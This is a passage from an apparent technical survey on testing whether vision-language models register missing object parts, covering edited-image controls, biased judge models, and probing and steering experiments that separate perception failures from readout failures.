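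Edited pairs largely avoid the problem because the tester decides whether the handle is there. They also show how the model answers for every cup with and without its handle, so the tester can count the PNS directly. In the worked example, where the cups with handles are the ones edited elsewhere, the PNS is 27 out of 100. Subtracting one rate from the other gives 26 because one cup gained the name when it lost its handle, which violates the monotonicity condition. From the two rates alone, a reader could still work out that the PNS was between 26% and 30%. Some of the 27 changes may be noise, though, if the model's answers vary between runs.

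The measure is most useful for comparing properties. The model answers "cup" for 98% of the original cups and 90% of the matching blocks, so the hollow makes a difference of 8 points, compared with 26 for the handle. For people, the hollow makes a difference of 90 points and the handle 5. The model depends more on the incidental property than on the defining one. But "necessary" here means necessary for the model to give a certain answer, so a strong cue can have a high PNS even if the model also answers that a cup could lack it.

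Researchers have applied the same idea to individual pixels. In a deletion test, they blank out the pixels that supposedly matter most and measure how far the classifier's probability for the class falls as they do so, with a faster fall scoring better. In an insertion test, they add those pixels back and measure how fast the probability rises. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) produced maps of important pixels that scored better than maps from GradCAM, a standard method, on both tests with three classifiers. Most of their maps looked to a person like meaningless blotches, often outside the object.

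Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that such scores can't replace human judgement. Another possibility is that the classifiers do depend on scattered pixels, at least when parts of the picture are blank. Either way, a large drop after blanking pixels doesn't show that the classifier was relying on a handle. Removing the whole handle and filling in the background makes the result easier to interpret, provided people can confirm that the edited picture looks like a cup without a handle.

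### Traces of editing

The cups edited elsewhere measure the effect of editing itself. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They erased a lesion, such as a polyp, from each of 219 medical images. In a second copy of each image, they left the lesion in place and used the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere. They asked nine commercial models whether the lesion was there.

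The score is the share of erased images for which the model answers "absent" or refers the case to someone else, minus the same share for the control images. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. So does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing, because it gives that answer for both the erased and control images. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect. They still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images.

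Erasing a lesion may leave traces of it, so specialists checked a sample of 36 erasures and accepted only 20. On those 20, the nine models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time, so poor erasure doesn't explain most of their errors.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited this way, and it scored 0.76. But it did no better than the untrained version on 103 unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, each pair from the same patient with and without a polyp, so what it had learned from edited images didn't carry over to real ones. This is a good reason to include some real cups without handles in a test, especially if a model may have trained on edited pictures.

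Traces of editing probably have a fairly small effect on most answers. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured this effect in two small models by editing patches of background in 99 pictures. These edits moved the log-odds of the model's answer (the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no") by 0.3 to 0.4, while erasing the object in question moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. Erasing a handle would probably have a smaller effect than erasing a whole object, so the traces could matter more in comparison.

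Editing left visible traces in Luo and colleagues' pictures. Annotators rated the images for signs of editing on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the edited images an average of 2.8 and the originals 1.4. A model's results on the unedited originals can't show how it responds to such traces.

Where possible, the control edit should change the cup itself, for example by repainting a patch of glaze. Changing the wallpaper behind the cup is too easy a comparison because it leaves the cup untouched. Software can also check that an edit stayed within its intended region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a program that outlines this region, then requires enough change in colour and structure inside it and very little outside.

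### Odd pictures, "yes" answers and unclear questions

A model may misname a cup without a handle because the picture is unusual. To test this, the tester needs an equally rare change that keeps the handle, such as adding a second one on the same side. If the model misnames both versions equally often, the missing handle isn't the specific cause. Cups made without handles, such as Chinese teacups, are another useful comparison because they normally look that way.

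A tendency to answer "yes" is easier to detect. Lee and colleagues gave each model a true statement and a false one about the same picture and counted the item as correct only if the model judged both correctly, so a model that accepts every statement scores zero. For the presence question, the tester can ask whether the edited cup has a handle and whether the original does, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right.

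A model can pass a blank-image test and still miss changes to a picture. When Ding and colleagues replaced Vo and colleagues' altered pictures with grey ones, 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed, which suggests that the model was using the image. Yet when its boxes showed different numbers of parts in the original and altered pictures, its answers to the two differed only 10.9% of the time. A picture of a pig, for example, seems to have made the model answer "four legs", so removing the pig changed the answer. Similarly, none of the models that Gurram and colleagues tested reported a lesion in a blank image, although they often reported one that had been removed from an image.

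Results are also hard to interpret when only part of the visual information is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested two models on yes-or-no questions about whole objects and found that accuracy fell by only about 3% when the models lost three quarters of their visual tokens. The models didn't necessarily ignore the picture, because the remaining quarter may have been enough to recognise an object such as a dog. But the result suggests that high accuracy on such questions is poor evidence that a model can detect something as small as a missing handle.

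Asking a question in several ways guards against the effects of any one wording, but asking about one cup in five ways doesn't produce five independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, just as a tester would resample whole photographs.

When labels are disputed, the tester should ask people to label each edited picture, as well as asking them whether cups need handles in general. In the worked example, the tester should also recalculate the score without the five disputed cups and report both scores. If leaving those cups out changes the conclusion, the test is inconclusive.

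### When another model marks the answers

Testers often use a model to check generated images or mark written answers, because human scoring is slow and expensive. If that model is also biased toward typical objects, its scores can contain the same error the test is meant to detect. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) looked for this bias in automatic scores of how well an image matches a text.

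Each item has a text and two generated images. The text might describe a bird on a rock near exactly two pebbles. The correct image shows an unusual bird, such as a penguin, with two pebbles. The wrong image shows a more typical bird, such as a robin, with a different number of pebbles. A scoring method fails the item if it scores the wrong image at least as high as the correct one. The benchmark also covers objects, such as a golf cart and a car, and people who fit or don't fit social stereotypes.

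The table shows how often each method scored the correct image higher. The human figure is the share of 900 items on which most annotators chose the correct image.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| VQAScore, based on questions about the image | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
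| CLIPScore, based on CLIP | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIPScore provides the clearest evidence of a preference for typical objects. A method that couldn't count pebbles but had no such preference would choose the correct image about half the time, and CLIPScore did much worse than that. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it scored each image separately on a four-point scale, and a tie counted as a failure. It may have given both images full marks without preferring the robin. That would still be a serious problem for a tester who needs a reliable judge.

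Roy and colleagues trained their own scoring model on similar items, and it chose the correct image 91% to 98% of the time, but its agreement with people was modest. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.18 to 0.23, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 between human annotators. Kappa can be low when both raters choose one option nearly every time, because chance agreement is then high. Even so, success on these items doesn't make the model a good general judge.

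A biased judge model could hide the errors a tester is looking for. Suppose a tester has 100 edited pictures of cups without handles and uses a judge model to discard any that no longer show a cup. If the judge rejects the same 30 pictures that the tested model misnames, the tested model will score 100% on the remaining 70.

Roy and colleagues used two models to filter their own images, but each model checked an image only against that image's full description, which named the penguin or the robin. A person who reviewed 900 of these decisions disagreed with 14% of them. For cups, people should decide which pictures to keep and which names to accept. A model can then compare the tested model's answers with the accepted names without seeing the pictures.

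## Finding where in the model the error arises

Suppose a tester erases a cup's handle and the model still reports one. This could be a *perception failure*, in which nothing in the model's internal states distinguishes this cup from one with a handle. It could also be a *readout failure*, in which the internal states register the missing handle but the model answers from what it has learned about typical cups. In that case, the error arises when the model turns its internal states into an answer.

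Fixing a perception failure needs a better image encoder, sharper images or training on more unusual images, such as the odd object pairs that Gairola and colleagues used. These would do little for a readout failure, because the information is already in the model. Developers would have to change how the model uses that information, through further training, a different prompt or direct changes to its internal states.

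Ding and colleagues tried to separate perception failures from readout failures by having models draw boxes, but the result depends on how well a model draws. Researchers who have a model's weights can look at its internal states instead. These should contain information about the missing handle after a readout failure but not after a perception failure. Strengthening that information should correct the answer after a readout failure.

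*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to counting black stones on a board. It compares three numbers: the true count, the count that can be read from the model's internal states, and the model's answer. If the same method were used on a picture of a five-legged dog, and the internal states showed five legs but the model answered "four", the error would come entirely from language rather than vision.

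### Probes and steering

A *linear probe* is a classifier that reads the hidden state at one layer of a model. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones.

In an invented example, the hidden state has three numbers, and the probe has weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.25 and a cutoff of zero. The state (2, −1, 4) gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is above the cutoff, so the probe outputs "handle missing". The state (1, −2, 2) gives 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1, so the probe outputs "handle present".

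A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. *Activation steering*, which Abassy and colleagues used on sentences about ducks and cars, tests whether it does by adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. Adding twice the probe's weights to (1, −2, 2) gives (2, 0, 2.5), which scores about 1.6, so the probe would switch to "handle missing". If the model's own answer doesn't change, the model probably isn't relying on that direction at that layer.

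### The edited pairs inside Qwen3-VL-8B

Luo and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 448 of their edited pairs. They trained a probe at each layer to tell edited images from originals, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. No photograph appeared in both the training and the test data.

The table shows how well each method separated edited images from originals. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen edited image ranks above a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

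| What separates the images | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Probe, layer 1 | 0.87 |
| Probe, layers 2 to 36 | 0.89–0.94 |
| Model's output step applied to layers 1 to 32 | 0.29–0.64 |
| Model's output step applied to layers 33 to 36 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Model's immediate answer, without reasoning | 0.82 |

The two rows about the output step come from a *logit lens*, which applies that step to an earlier layer as if it were the last. The low scores may only mean that earlier layers hold the information in a form the output step can't use.

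The probe did better than the immediate answer, so the model's answer did not reflect all the information available at the end of the prompt. When the model reasoned first, it answered "not visible" for only 29.4% of the edited images. This percentage is not directly comparable to the scores, because a model could rank every edited image above every original and still rarely answer "not visible" if its threshold for that answer were too high. Qwen's immediate answer gave "not visible" an average probability of 0.42 on edited images and 0.09 on originals, so the missing part affected the answer, but often not enough to change it.

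Luo and colleagues then steered the model on 179 pairs they had not used to find the directions. They tried the probe's direction and a simpler one, the difference between the average hidden states of edited and original images.

| Direction and layer | Type of answer | Edited: "not visible" | Originals: "not visible" (wrong) | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, layer 18 | Immediate | 37.4% → 54.7% | 5.6% → 13.4% | 65.9% → 70.7% |
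| Probe, layer 33 | Immediate | 37.4% → 39.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 65.9% → 67.0% |
| Difference of averages, layer 27 | After reasoning | 27.9% → 65.2% | 2.8% → 21.8% | 62.6% → 71.7% |
| Probe, layer 27 | After reasoning | 27.9% → 25.1% | 2.8% → 2.8% | 62.6% → 61.2% |

Steering improved balanced accuracy by at most about 9 points, and that improvement came with many more false reports that a part was missing, because steering pushes every image in the same direction. In the immediate answers, the separation score stayed at about 0.83 regardless of steering strength, so steering made the model more willing to answer "not visible" but no better at telling which images lacked the part. The results don't include a control that steers in a random direction, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

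The careful-inspector prompt raised accuracy on edited images by 16 points, but the probe's scores rose only slightly, to between 0.92 and 0.96. This fits a readout failure, since the answers improved much more than the information available did.

The main weakness is that the probe learned to separate edited images from originals, which it could do without detecting a missing part. Luo and colleagues resized each edited picture to match its original, but other traces of editing remained. They trained probes on the visual tokens from two areas of each picture, one around the removed part and one far from it. The probes for the distant area separated the images just as well, at 0.734 compared with 0.727, so they were probably detecting the edit rather than the missing part, at least in the visual tokens.

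The control edits used in scoring would also help here. A tester could train the probe to distinguish cups whose handles have been removed from cups with an equal area edited elsewhere. Both sets would contain traces of editing, but only the first would lack handles.

### Reading the number of legs

A probe that predicts a count is less prone to this problem. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. They trained a small network at each layer to predict a count from one to nine.

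They looked at the pictures for which Qwen2.5-VL wrongly gave the usual count. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer, before the usual count became more probable. So the information needed for the right answer was often available. Traces of editing could still have helped the probe, because Vo and colleagues altered every animal by adding one leg, and a probe could learn that an edited-looking bird has three legs.

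Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They ran the smaller model on an ordinary picture and replaced its hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the altered picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this shifted the log-odds from the usual count towards the altered one. Replacing the state in the middle layers had almost no effect. The effect rose from 0.07 to 0.23 within layer 27, at the step where the model draws information from other positions in the input, and reached 0.30 at the last layer.

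Even 0.30 is a small effect, because it changes the odds by a factor of only e^0.30, or about 1.35. Odds of 10 to 1 for "two legs" would fall to about 7.4 to 1. Replacing the state at the last layer reproduces the model's whole response to the altered picture, so on average the extra leg barely influenced the answer, even though a probe could often detect it.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

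In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common readout failures are on ordinary photographs. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of an object. For each wrong answer, they used probes to check whether the model's visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. They found both in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

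Probes can find evidence by luck, so Veikherman and colleagues also added noise to the object and measured how often the probes then found nothing. This gives a cautious minimum:

minimum share = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. If that share rose to about 69% with noise, the minimum would be 1 − 0.156/0.69, or about 77%, close to the reported 77.5%. Qwen's minimum was 61.0%.

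Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis of readout failure in the first group, but about three quarters of that group's errors remained. A missing handle may also be harder for a model to detect than a traffic light's red colour, because removing the handle leaves only background.

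Researchers have also used attention weights alone as evidence. These weights determine how much each position in the input contributes to the next step. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's deeper layers attended more to the part of the picture containing the answer than to the rest, even when the model answered wrongly. Darkening everything else in the picture raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models.

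Attending to the right place is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a model could attend to the side of a cup where handles usually are and still fail to register that this cup's handle is missing. The improvement from darkening is also hard to interpret, since darkening could make the evidence easier to perceive. For the LLaVA and InternVL models, half of the eight, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose the area to highlight, so those gains don't show that the models themselves had attended to the right place. The four tasks mostly involved reading text in documents and photographs rather than recognising parts.

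*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) used probes on simple diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified an arrow's direction 53.9% of the time and whether a path joined two shapes 55.9% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes could read both the direction and the path from the model's hidden states, though the path only weakly, and by a lenient standard that counted any probe accuracy above chance as success.

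Probes can easily take shortcuts. In early trials, some probes scored almost perfectly by detecting any colour in a small area of the diagram, without identifying the shape in question. Adding diagrams that lacked the shape, with "not there" as the right answer, fixed this.

To test whether the model used the information the probes could read, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the most informative positions with an average state. Accuracy on a shape's outline fell by up to 55.7 points more than when they replaced the same number of random positions. The test was uninformative for arrow direction and paths, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance. Expectation is an unlikely cause of those errors, because the arrows in a random diagram have no usual direction. A model can fail to use information it has registered even when it has no strong expectation.

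The information can also get lost at different stages in the model. Zhang (*Seen but Unsaid*, 2026) asked models which of four marked shapes or points in one picture matched a marked shape or point in another. When the matching shape was an exact copy, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe of its internal activations at the position where it answers was right 64% of the time. Strengthening or removing the signal this probe read changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model was not using it.

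When a model had to match points on two different objects of the same kind, the necessary information was in the visual tokens but did not reach the position where the model answers. Training only the components that compare the two pictures, 0.02% of the model, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 percentage points. To locate an error about a cup without a handle, a tester should therefore probe both the visual tokens and the end of the prompt.

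### Errors that begin with misreading the picture

Evidence from written reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about visual illusions and anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%, while people averaged 93.30%. On the anomalies, which are the closest to a cup without a handle, the model scored about 44% and people about 87%.

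Hou and colleagues read the responses of several models and found that most types of error began when the model misread a detail and then reasoned from the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning rarely helped, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell slightly, from 55.01% to 54.86%. But they also describe models that extracted the right detail, then treated it as doubtful and reverted to what is usual, which is a readout failure.

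They did not count how often each happened, and a model's written explanation is an unreliable guide to what the model has encoded. A model that writes "the hand has five fingers" appears to have misread the picture, but a probe might still detect six in its hidden states, as probes often could with the ostrich's legs. The probe results are therefore better evidence of what information is available inside a model, although they come from small open models. Only the companies can run the same tests on the commercial models that did best on the edited pairs.

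### Which properties can be read from an image encoder

Testing for defining properties also requires knowing which properties an image encoder captures. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained probes for 278 attributes, including colours, parts, uses and tastes, across 1,854 kinds of object. They averaged the vectors of each kind's photographs and tested each probe on kinds left out of its training data. The scores below are averages over the attributes of each probe's score out of 100, minus the score expected from random guessing.

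| Model | Trained on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 50.1 |
| CLIP's image encoder | Images and text | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder | Images and text | 46.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Images only | 47.0 |
| Gemma | Text only | 49.8 |
| SigLIP before training | Nothing | 15.4 |

Probes most easily detected what kind of animal or object something is, how it moves and how it tastes. Image encoders also did well on what objects are used for, which a photograph often doesn't show. Oneata and colleagues suggest one reason is that some attributes largely coincide with a broad category. Nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, for example, so a probe can succeed by detecting food without any information about taste. For all the models, probes tended to do better on attributes found mostly within one broad category.

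A probe for "has a handle" could likewise learn to detect kitchenware. It would also learn only which kinds of object usually have handles, because GPT-4o labelled each attribute by whether it was common in that kind. Averaging the photographs hides any single cup without a handle.

### Why a readable property need not be a defining one

Even a probe that could find the handle in each photograph would not show that the model treats a handle as a requirement for being a cup. Of two models with the same image encoder, one might call a cup without a handle "a cup", while the other calls it "a bowl" and answers that cups must have handles. A probe on the encoder would give identical results for both, because they differ in how the rest of each model uses the information.

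Steering is a better way to test whether the model's name for an object depends on a defining property. A tester could show the model an ordinary cup, push its hidden state towards "no handle" and ask what the object is, then do the same for "no hollow". If only the second push stops the model from answering "cup", the name depends on the defining property. If the first push also changes the name, the model may treat the handle as a requirement or just as a strong cue. Editing the picture leaves the same ambiguity.

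To look for a representation of the requirement itself, a tester could train a probe on pairs of kinds and properties, such as "cup" and "hollow", that judges have labelled defining or incidental. The defining and incidental pairs would need to match in prevalence and cue validity, and the test pairs should use kinds and properties that were not in the training set. The tester would then steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its answers to necessity questions change.
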